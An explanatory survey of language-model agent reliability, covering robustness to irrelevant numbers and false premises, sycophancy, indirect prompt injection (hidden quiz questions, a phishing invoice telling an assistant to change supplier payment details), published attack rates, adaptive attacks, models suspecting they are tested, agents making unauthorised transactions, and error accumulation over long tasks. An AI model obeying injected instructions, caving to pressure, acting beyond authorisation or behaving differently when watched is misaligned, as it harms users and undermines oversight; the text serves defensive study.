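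Stability also measures how much text changed, so a short instruction that reverses the task counts for less than a long, harmless addition. The collapse point for unanswerable problems compares how often a model recognises them with a threshold based on its arithmetic score. Phi-4-mini's poor arithmetic gave it a threshold of only 0.58, compared with 0.78 for o4-mini, which partly explains why the weakest model seems to last longest. GPT-4o mini graded the responses to unanswerable problems, including its own, and Golsefid had not yet compared its grades with human ones. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern is better evidence about what to test than about how current models score.

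### Irrelevant details

Suppose a clerk asks for the cost of 40 chairs at £25 each and mentions that the supplier has been in business for 12 years. The 12 doesn't affect the answer, but school problems rarely include a number that the solution doesn't need. A model trained on such problems could therefore have learnt to use every number it finds, because that works on most of them.

*BanglaMATH* (2025) added sentences to school math problems in Bangla. Each sentence fitted the context and contained one unneeded number. Adding two of these sentences lowered accuracy by about 20% for both models tested, and the models often used the unneeded numbers in their answers.

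Misleading numbers can also appear in the examples that accompany a problem. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) added irrelevant numbers to worked examples while keeping their solutions correct. On the harder problems, accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, but didn't fall for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. The largest version did lose about six points on the easier problems.

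Stronger models seem to have largely overcome this weakness in simple arithmetic. In Golsefid's test, GPT-4o mini's accuracy collapsed at the mildest level of added irrelevant sentences, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost as well as on the original problems.

### False and impossible premises

If a director asks why a supplier charged the firm twice in March when there was only one charge, a good answer corrects the mistake. A model that instead explains the double charge invents a reason, which may sound plausible.

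*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a deployed model that runs on the user's own device with 110 questions based on false premises. The model invented answers to 69.1% of them, and a similar Llama model did so 56 percentage points less often. General overconfidence could explain this, but making the on-device model more cautious overall would not have fixed it, since the model already treated most sound questions as answerable. It wrongly declined only 0.7% of 150 such questions.

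False premises may be easier to spot in questions written for a test than in real ones. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used real questions from Reddit, half of which had a false premise. Small open models answered those as fluently as the sound questions. When asked directly whether the premises were sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave an average soundness score of 0.93 to the sound questions and 0.84 to the others, so a firm that relied on such a check would miss most of the false premises.

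In Golsefid's results, the share of unanswerable problems that the models recognised varied greatly with the type of problem. The table gives this share as a range across the four models.

| Why the problem has no answer | Recognised |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 92–95% |
| It cites fabricated evidence | 78–90% |
| Nobody can know the value yet | 36–74% |
| It refers to something that doesn't exist | 33–67% |
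| Its premise is impossible | 7–47% |

Phi-4-mini recognised 47% of impossible premises, while the other three models recognised only 7 or 8%. One plausible explanation is that models can still complete the calculation when a premise is impossible, but not when a number is missing. If a box holds 12 eggs and someone takes out 15, subtraction still gives −3. The prompt also asked for a final number, which may have discouraged the models from objecting. The request can't be the whole explanation, because it didn't stop them from declining when information was missing.

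How much models have improved on this kind of failure depends on how obvious the falsehood is. *MultiHoax* (2025) notes that newer models easily handle the false-premise questions that earlier models got wrong, and argues for subtler tests. OpenAI tests a practical version, in which a task needs a web search but the search tool doesn't work. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the broken tool in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

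### Conflicting instructions and repeated pressure

The conflicting instructions in Golsefid's test ranged from a tentative suggestion to a command that claimed special authority. GPT-4o mini collapsed at level 2, where the instructions were hints to use the wrong operation, such as adding when the problem requires multiplying. The two strongest models collapsed only at the most forceful level.

These responses weren't always clearly wrong. Golsefid added the conflicting text to the problem, and a model that obeys the last instruction in a message may be doing what the user appears to want. Deployed agents can receive the developer's instructions, the user's request and outside documents as separately labelled parts. OpenAI reports that, in its own automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of user attempts to override higher-priority instructions.

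Clear rules also help when instructions are ambiguous rather than contradictory. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces with vague requests and similar-looking files. Every task had a safe solution, but GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised transaction in 38.0% of the relevant cases. A written policy on when to ask for approval reduced this to 7.4%. The policy reduced GPT-6 Astra's rate from 6.8% to 4.3%.

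Pressure can also build up over several turns. Suppose an agent correctly adds 20% tax to £1,250 and reports £1,500, and the user replies that this looks wrong. If the agent is right 95% of the time, and users object to 10% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, this objection should lower the agent's confidence in its answer to 70%. Repeating the objection without a new reason adds almost no evidence. But an agent that counted the repetition as fresh evidence would lower its confidence to 23% and abandon a correct answer.

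Golsefid cites a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues as evidence that models under pressure show this kind of deference, usually called sycophancy. Golsefid's own test used single messages, so GPT-4o mini's collapse shows only the effect of one wrong hint. A test of repeated pressure needs to measure both how often the model gives up a right answer after an unsupported objection and how often it corrects a wrong one. A model that never changed its answer would do perfectly on the first measure but would never correct the real errors that users pointed out. The agent's concessions also stay in the conversation, where they can affect later steps through self-conditioning.

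### Instructions hidden in documents and web pages

An agent that works with documents reads text from people who have no authority over it. If the agent follows instructions in that text, the failure is called indirect prompt injection. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes a harmless case. He gave the AI assistants Claude and Codex an algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. The visible page had five questions, but the extractable text in one version of the file included a sixth, which both assistants solved. Their algebra was right, but text in the file had changed the task without the user's knowledge.

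The same failure can cost a company that uses an AI agent to process invoices a lot of money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that the security company Barracuda described an invoice email with hidden text instructing the recipient's AI assistant to add an urgent task to its summary. The task was to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda recommended controls including human approval for payments and changes to suppliers' records.

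Developers now publish rates for this kind of failure. The most comparable rates come from the security firm Gray Swan, whose tests measure the probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over scenarios. OpenAI published results for its own models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the results Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

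| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Schneier |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Schneier |

GPT-5.6 Sol has two different rates, so the attacks or test conditions probably differed, and the table can't be used to compare GPT-6 Astra exactly with Claude Opus 5. Both developers' newer models clearly improved on their older ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test included.

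Other published results are better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Anthropic's browser agent in 129 scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol followed improper instructions on OpenAI's simulated message board 52% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never followed them.

Low success rates still matter when attackers can try many times. A single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, so a fraudster who sent one invoice to each of 10,000 firms could expect about 20 successes if the attacks were as good as those in the test. In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of indirect attacks that its models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. Over 100 independent attempts, that would reduce the chance of at least one attack succeeding from 98% to 19%.

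The success rate of attacks also depends on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. A firm therefore needs the rate for the kind of work its agent does.

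### Fixed attacks and opponents who adapt

A model's measured failure rate also depends on which attacks are used to test it. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Every model failed on some attempts, from 0.5% of them for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the strong attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on 4.7% of single attempts, about nine times as often. A competition's average includes many weak attempts, while a benchmark can include only attacks that have worked before.

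A benchmark of strong attacks can still overstate robustness if the attacks are fixed. It includes only some of the attacks an opponent could try, so the true worst case is at least as bad as the worst result measured and may be much worse. Published attacks may also have shaped the models and their defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defences with almost no reported successful attacks on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to defeat with new attacks. Across a selected set of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and a group of human testers succeeded in all of them.

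*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against both fixed attacks and attacks optimised against the defence in place. Several defences had low failure rates against the fixed attacks but failed up to 50% of the time against the optimised ones. These tests used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the 50% figure does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. The results do show that a defence that performs well against fixed attacks may still fail against an attacker who adapts to it.

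Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily protect it better against new ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated tools for testing a small model. One found 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. After the researchers retrained the model on each collection, new attacks succeeded up to 47.5% of the time against the version trained on the larger collection and 27.5% against the other. The difference was only eight cases out of 40, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the larger collection consisted mostly of rewordings of a few attacks, so the model learned little from it about other kinds.

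The researchers' own training method rewarded variety and taught agents to check that each action served the user's request. After this training, fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who kept revising their attempts still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 difficult cases.

The same research also measured how often the agent completed the user's task, which the attack success rate doesn't show. One detection tool blocked slightly more attacks than the new training method, but it removed every document it flagged, along with the information the agent needed. With this tool, the agent completed only 16.19% of tasks under attack. When there was no attack, the agent completed 64.95% of tasks after training with the new method, compared with 61.86% before.

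Even an adaptive test may not represent ordinary work if a model behaves differently when its situation looks like a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two newest models, more often than other recent Claude models, expressed suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It supplements its tests with evaluations by outside organisations and reviews of internal transcripts.

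## How errors accumulate over long tasks

Much of the text an agent works from is its own. By the two-hundredth invoice in a batch, the agent's earlier entries and notes may take up more of its input than the suppliers' documents do. During next-token training, the model always predicted from text that people had written, and the correct token replaced each of its predictions. In use, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next one. A long task can therefore cause distribution shift even if every invoice is of a familiar kind and nobody is trying to mislead the agent.

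Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. It can lead to error amplification, in which small prediction errors grow as the output gets longer. Suppose an agent gets one invoice in 1,000 wrong while its records are accurate, but one in two once they contain a mistake. Ledgers kept by competent people contain few mistakes, so the prediction loss on them barely depends on the higher error rate. If the lower rate applied throughout, a batch of 400 invoices would contain 0.4 errors on average. If the higher rate applies after the first mistake, the average is 35. In a batch of 800 it is 125, because a longer batch has more chances for a first mistake and more invoices left to process after it.

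### Independent steps

The simplest model of a long task leaves amplification out. Every step succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and nothing corrects a mistake. The chance of completing t steps is then p^t, and the longest task that succeeds with probability s has this many steps:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
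|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

An agent that is right on 99% of invoices would complete a batch of 400 without a mistake only 2% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy it would do so 67% of the time, and at 99.99%, 96% of the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws the optimistic conclusion from this formula that short tests can make progress seem to be slowing while the length of task a model can complete is growing quickly. On a test of single steps, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy adds less than one point, and going on to 99.99% adds less than a tenth of a point. Yet each improvement makes the feasible task ten times as long.

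Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a critic of language models, drew the opposite conclusion from similar assumptions. On a 2023 slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", he argued that if each token has some chance of making an answer wrong, the answer's chance of being correct falls exponentially with its length. With an error rate of 0.1% per token, an answer of 2,000 tokens would be right 14% of the time.

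The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't rule out any particular length, since any length is achievable if p is high enough. It also describes tokens poorly, because many can be replaced by an equally good wording, and a model can write a wrong figure and correct it in the next sentence. Whether LeCun's conclusion holds depends on how small the error rate can get, whether errors are independent, and how often the model repairs them.

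### What a low loss guarantees over a long text

The prediction loss can't settle this, because even a very small error per token becomes large when summed over a long text. Suppose a model's KL divergence is 0.001 nats per token, a 250th of Chinchilla's estimated error. Over a report of 2,000 tokens, it adds up to 2 nats. Pinsker's inequality converts this sum into a limit on how differently the model and the human writers can behave:

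TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the writers give to any event. If the event is "the report is correct", the model's success rate can be at most TV below the writers'. With a KL divergence of 2 nats, the limit on TV is 1, so the writers could succeed every time and the model never. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which is tighter for large divergences, gives a limit of 0.93, which is hardly more useful.

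Pinsker's inequality guarantees that a model's success rate is within five percentage points of the writers' only if the model's total error is at most 0.005 nats. Over 2,000 tokens, that averages 0.0000025 nats per token, a hundred-thousandth of Chinchilla's estimated error per token.

Developers compute the loss on human text, but the inequality shows that a small enough total loss would also limit exposure bias, because it would constrain what the model does when it continues from its own output. The theoretical question is when training can make the total that small.

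### When length need not matter

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. Next-token prediction is a special case, with a writer as the expert and tokens as the actions. Earlier theory suggested that the cost of mistakes could grow with the square of the length, much as it nearly does in the batches of 400 and 800 invoices. Foster and colleagues proved that training on the logarithmic loss, the same penalty that language models use, can avoid this. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, their guarantee is:

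expert's score − model's score ≤ 8R ln(2M/δ) / n

Here R is the highest possible score for the whole task, M is the number of models that training can choose between, n is the number of demonstrations, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The formula doesn't include the task's length. With a million candidate models, 10,000 demonstrations, a δ of 5% and a score of 1 for success, the model's success rate is at most 1.4 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task has 100 steps or 100,000.

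The proof relies on counting the demonstrations in which the model would depart from the expert at any point. Until the first departure, the model is in the same situations that the expert would be in, so there is no distribution shift yet. Whatever happens afterwards can worsen its performance by at most R. Longer demonstrations also give training more opportunities to penalise a model that tends to depart from the expert.

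The guarantee requires that one of the candidate models match the expert exactly and that the total score not grow with length. If each invoice earned a point, the shortfall could grow in proportion to the number of invoices, though not with its square. The model must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, because otherwise the number of candidates grows with length. If the expert sometimes acts differently in the same situation, as writers do, the error shrinks more slowly as demonstrations are added, but it still doesn't depend on length when the total score is fixed.

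In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer episodes were no harder to imitate. Longer strings were harder to imitate in a language task that required closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex expert to imitate, and a measure of the expert network's complexity rose with length.

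### When the right model is not available

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, drop the assumption that one candidate matches the expert exactly. They compare the model that training selects with the best one it could have selected:

(selected model's distance from the truth)² ≤ C × (best model's distance)² + sampling error

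The distance here is the Hellinger distance between distributions of whole texts, which is closely related to total variation. C is the approximation factor, and if it is 1, training with unlimited data finds a model as good as the best available. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for any method that adds up a separate loss for each token, C can grow at least in proportion to the length of the text.

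Next-token training can favour a model that performs worse on long texts. Suppose model A reproduces 999 kinds of report perfectly but fails on one kind in 1,000, where its excess loss is 5 nats per token. Its average excess loss is 0.005 nats per token. Model B gives a 0.4% probability to an impossible token at every step, so its excess loss is 0.004 nats per token on every report. B therefore has the lower prediction loss. It makes a mistake in only 4% of ten-token texts, but it completes only about one in 3,000 texts of 2,000 tokens without a mistake. At that length, A still succeeds on 99.9% of reports.

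The general theorem is limited because its proof uses a specially constructed task and models with separate parameters for every step. In that construction, the best model's squared distance is also only 2^−H for a text of H tokens. At 20 tokens that is about one in a million, so even 20 times that amount is negligible. A separate result for the ordinary logarithmic loss doesn't depend on such a tiny error. In that result, the growth with length can lead to a very poor model even when a nearly perfect one is available.

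The training data contain enough information to avoid amplification. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a method that keeps C constant as texts get longer by comparing the probabilities that candidate models give to whole texts, but it is impractical for large models. They also prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can make C independent of length for a simplified class of language models.

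Real language models probably don't meet the condition that Foster and colleagues need. In the Chinchilla formula, the term for the number of parameters leaves an error of 0.083 nats per token that no amount of extra text would remove. This puts the models in the situation that Rohatgi and colleagues study, but their worst-case theorem doesn't determine how much errors are amplified in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover reinforcement learning that rewards the outcome of a whole task, because that training doesn't add up separate token losses. The effect of task length on post-trained agents therefore has to be measured.

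### Adding up a running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a task whose only difficulty is repeating an easy step many times. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of several common five-letter words. In each turn it receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. Because the prompt supplies both the knowledge and the plan, the task tests execution (carrying out the steps) separately from planning (choosing them).

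The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without working through the steps first. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. If turns were independent, this would imply an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn or less, well below its accuracy on the first turn. Larger models lasted for considerably more turns, although the task didn't require the extra knowledge that larger models usually have.

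The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on, contrary to the p^t model. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the language model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so errors carried over from earlier turns don't explain the decline.

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation had grown longer or because it now contained mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled the share that were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose, so length was not the only cause. The researchers call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning.

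Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell too when it contained planted errors. Larger scale therefore reduced the loss of accuracy caused by task length, but not the loss caused by earlier mistakes.

Like a misleading prompt, earlier mistakes change what a text predictor infers about the document it is continuing. Suppose 99% of ledgers come from careful clerks who get 1% of entries wrong, and the rest from careless clerks who get 30% wrong. A predictor should give the first entry in a ledger a 1.3% chance of being wrong. If two of the first ten entries are wrong, the chance of an error in the next one rises to about 12%, and if three are wrong, to 29%. These predictions are accurate for ledgers, but an agent that uses them to write its own entries will make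 more errors once it has made a few.

### Thinking before each answer

When the Qwen3 models could reason before answering, however, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever share of the history was wrong, even when all of it was. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or earlier turns may have influenced the models less, because the software removed their old reasoning from the conversation and their new reasoning didn't refer back to their old answers.

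Models that didn't reason became more accurate when the researchers showed them only the most recent turns, which supports the second explanation. Removing older turns works for a running total because only the latest total matters, but it would be risky for an invoice agent that needs to refer to a dispute from 200 invoices ago. Telling models to check their previous answers worked less well. The checks used up the available context, and the models sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

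A separate test measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. With reasoning, the results were:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors at each step are independent, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet's to about one in 1,900. The test has only one turn, so it doesn't measure self-conditioning on earlier turns. All four models date from 2025, and newer models may score higher. In theory, a list of numbers can also be added in parallel, and a future model might learn to do this instead of adding them one by one.

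Later research casts doubt on whether thinking cures self-conditioning in general. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts into the context of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. Performance fell by 10 to 20%, and the models' new reasoning had errors similar in structure to those in the failed attempts. The effect remained even when the models were told, or correctly recognised, that the attempts were wrong.

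The two studies may differ because the earlier text is more useful to the model in one than in the other. An old running total is of little use for looking up the next number, so a reasoning model can ignore it. A failed solution to the same problem contains a method, and parts of that method may be right. An agent revising its own work is closer to the second case.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) examined long answers whose many parts software can check. Reasoning models were far more accurate than ordinary instruction-tuned ones, but in both groups a part was less likely to be right when more of the earlier parts were wrong, with code a partial exception. This correlation could also arise because some problems are harder throughout, so experiments that plant errors give stronger evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones.

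Developers can reduce this effect through training. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on prompts containing artificial errors made models much better at resisting misleading contexts. The gains were limited when models made repeated attempts and the errors were their own. The model may then be following its earlier mistakes, but it may also be unable to solve the problem.

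### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The difference between planning and execution is central to an argument about a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues. They tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size, and the models eventually failed, even when they had done well on smaller versions. The researchers took this as a sign that the models' apparent reasoning was partly an illusion.

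Sinha and colleagues disagree. They argue that the models must have had the correct plan, because the models followed it for many steps before going wrong. On this view, a longer puzzle gives a model more chances to make a mistake but doesn't require reasoning the model can't do.

The Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles, shows how unreliable execution can look like a sudden loss of ability. The player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length. A model that makes every move with 99.9% accuracy would succeed as follows:

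| Discs | Moves | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The success rate falls almost to zero when four discs are added, although the model is as accurate on each move as before. Such a fall therefore does not by itself show that the model's reasoning has broken down.

The running-sum experiment shows that execution can fail even when a task requires no planning, but it doesn't prove that execution failed in the puzzles. A model might instead copy the opening of a familiar solution and then lose track of why the moves work, which would be a failure of understanding rather than execution. To tell the two apart, researchers could start models from correct positions midway through a long solution. If execution were the problem, the models should do about as well from there as from the beginning.

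Researchers also disagree about what "reasoning" should include. Somebody who understands the Tower of Hanoi could write a short program to solve it, and so could an agent with access to a computer. Sinha and colleagues accept that tools can take over some of the execution, but note that many steps are too loosely defined to turn into a program, and that calling the right tools over a long task also takes reliable execution. If an employer's invoices are wrong, the problem is the same whether planning or execution failed, but the remedy is different.

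### Bunched errors and repairs

Errors tend to cluster in practice, although the p^t model assumes that they are spread evenly. Suppose an agent makes an average of one mistake per 1,000 invoices. If the mistakes are independent, 67% of 400-invoice batches will contain none. If they all occur in one batch in ten, for example because those batches include a confusing supplier, 90% of batches will contain none, even though the agent's average accuracy per invoice is the same.

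Tests by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, provide evidence of such clustering. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of repeated attempts at the same tasks. In 83% of cases, an agent's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% that would be expected if the attempts were independent.

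Repairs also change the arithmetic. If an agent makes an error with probability e at each step and repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm, its effective accuracy is:

p = 1 − e(1 − r)

An agent that gets 1% of steps wrong and repairs none of them has an even chance of completing 69 steps with no errors left. If it repairs 90% of its errors, that number rises to 693 steps. But if its checking also introduces an error into one of every 1,000 correct steps, the number falls to about 348.

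*When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents that had repaired one error repaired 57% of later errors. They repaired 76% of later errors of the same type as the first and 48% of those of a different type. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps, repairing 57% of them would lengthen the task it has an even chance of completing from 69 steps to about 160. The repair rate for errors in general may be lower, because these agents had already shown that they could recover once. Repairing one error also doesn't guarantee success, since others may remain.

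Sinha and colleagues found signs of the opposite pattern in written descriptions of agents' failures on three other tests. They judged that something like self-conditioning contributed to about 20% of failures on GAIA, which sets questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Some agents kept repeating a failed search or misjudged their progress from their own earlier notes. The researchers acknowledge that deciding which steps were wrong is subjective in tasks like these.

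How much errors accumulate depends largely on whether the agent gets outside information. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that models don't reliably improve their reasoning when they rely only on their own judgement, and may make it worse. It also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer errors but deeper ones, which are harder to find by self-checking. An invoice agent can catch an error more easily when a bank statement disagrees with its ledger, because the mismatch doesn't depend on the agent's own judgement.

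### A constant risk of failure

If repairs become more or less effective as a task goes on, the risk of failure should change too. The chance of failing in the next minute, given success so far, is called the hazard. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that it is roughly constant, so that an agent's success rate on a task that takes a skilled person t minutes is:

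S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the p^t model with task length measured in minutes instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, and the half-life h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's results on 170 tasks roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. He compared the fits by eye and called for a formal test.

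Ord's model predicts that the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time is 0.32 times as long as the longest it completes 50% of the time. METR had measured these lengths as 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

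People did not fit Ord's constant-hazard model. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, so the model predicts success on only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, but he halves the success rate each time the length doubles, when his model squares it.) People might be better at recovering from errors, but Ord noted that combining results from people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

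In early 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp[−(t/c)^κ], where c sets the scale. The hazard rate, which is the risk of failing at each point in a task given success so far, is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then withdrew his hypothesis of a constant hazard rate and wrote that agents' hazard rates probably fall as a task goes on.

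The choice of curve has large practical effects away from the 50% point. The table compares two agents that both succeed half the time on ten-hour tasks:

| | Constant hazard | Declining hazard (κ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 32% |
| Longest task at 80% success | 3.2 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Longest task at 99% success | 9 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

A declining hazard is therefore good news for very long tasks but bad news for a firm that needs near-perfect reliability on short ones.

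Zhao argues that because tasks vary in difficulty, the Weibull fits don't show that the hazard declines within any single task. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of ten. The agent soon fails most of the hard tasks, so the runs that haven't yet failed are mainly on easy ones. Across all tasks, the hazard falls from 0.38 to 0.07 per hour over ten hours, although it stays constant within each task. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and mixed difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, which looks like a steep decline in hazard. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

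Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. With a constant hazard, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a two-hour task, so the chance that both short attempts succeed should equal the chance that the long one does, even if some tasks are harder than others. If the hazard declined within a task, two fresh starts would be riskier than one long attempt.

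Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data and found no clear evidence that the hazard declined for any model. For the five strongest models in the older release, the results suggested a rising hazard, as expected under error amplification. Results from the newer release were less clear. When Zhao used only tasks that people had actually been timed on, none of the ten strongest models gave a significant result.

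These results depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that attempts at a task are independent and that short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulty. The evidence for a rising hazard could also mean that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. METR's data can't distinguish these possibilities because no task appears at more than one length. A firm could tell them apart by giving its agent the first 50, 100, 200 and 400 invoices of the same batch, several times each.

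## Tasks without predefined success criteria

A firm can compare its agent's work on 50 invoices with its work on 400 because it can tell which entries are right. It has no such check for the finance director's request to "sort out the supplier accounts", so two careful accountants could hand in different reports and both claim to have done the job.

### What the missing criterion leaves to the agent

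When a task comes with a test, the agent can work until the test passes. Without a test, it has to choose a standard, judge its draft against it, and decide whether to improve the draft, start again or stop. A mistake in any of these steps can spoil a report even if every calculation in it is correct.

Suppose one in five of an agent's drafts would satisfy the director, and the agent writes new drafts until one passes its own check. If the check passes 95% of good drafts and 1% of bad ones, as a good software test might, the agent writes about five drafts on average, and 96% of the reports it hands in are good. If the check passes half of the bad drafts instead of 1%, the agent writes fewer than two drafts on average, and only 32% of its reports are good. The agent's drafts are equally good in both cases, but with the weaker check it stops too early.

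Reinforcement learning on checkable answers gives a model little practice at deciding what counts as a good result. The scoring program already contains the standard, so the model earns its reward by meeting it and never has to choose one. Developers can have people or another model score open-ended work instead, but those graders may also be unsure what a good result looks like, and training then rewards work they wrongly score highly.

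### Two unpublished research questions

Part of doing research is working out what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on this with a method they call shadow evaluation. They took research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and one or more of the paper's authors reviewed the result as they would a conference submission. The agents therefore could not have memorised the findings or looked them up, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

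The usual alternative is to send machine-written papers to anonymous peer review, which is a noisy test. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

One of the two questions, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other, from a group at the University of Toronto, was how to detect distribution shift in general-purpose models that make predictions from tables of data. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different developers. Each had $3,000 of model use, rented graphics processors, web access and six days, including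 a one-day extension. Each could also get reviews from a second agent, which saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty processor set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable rewrite, but they didn't help with the research. The agents did better than Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators had predicted, since nine of the 11 who answered the question beforehand expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors.

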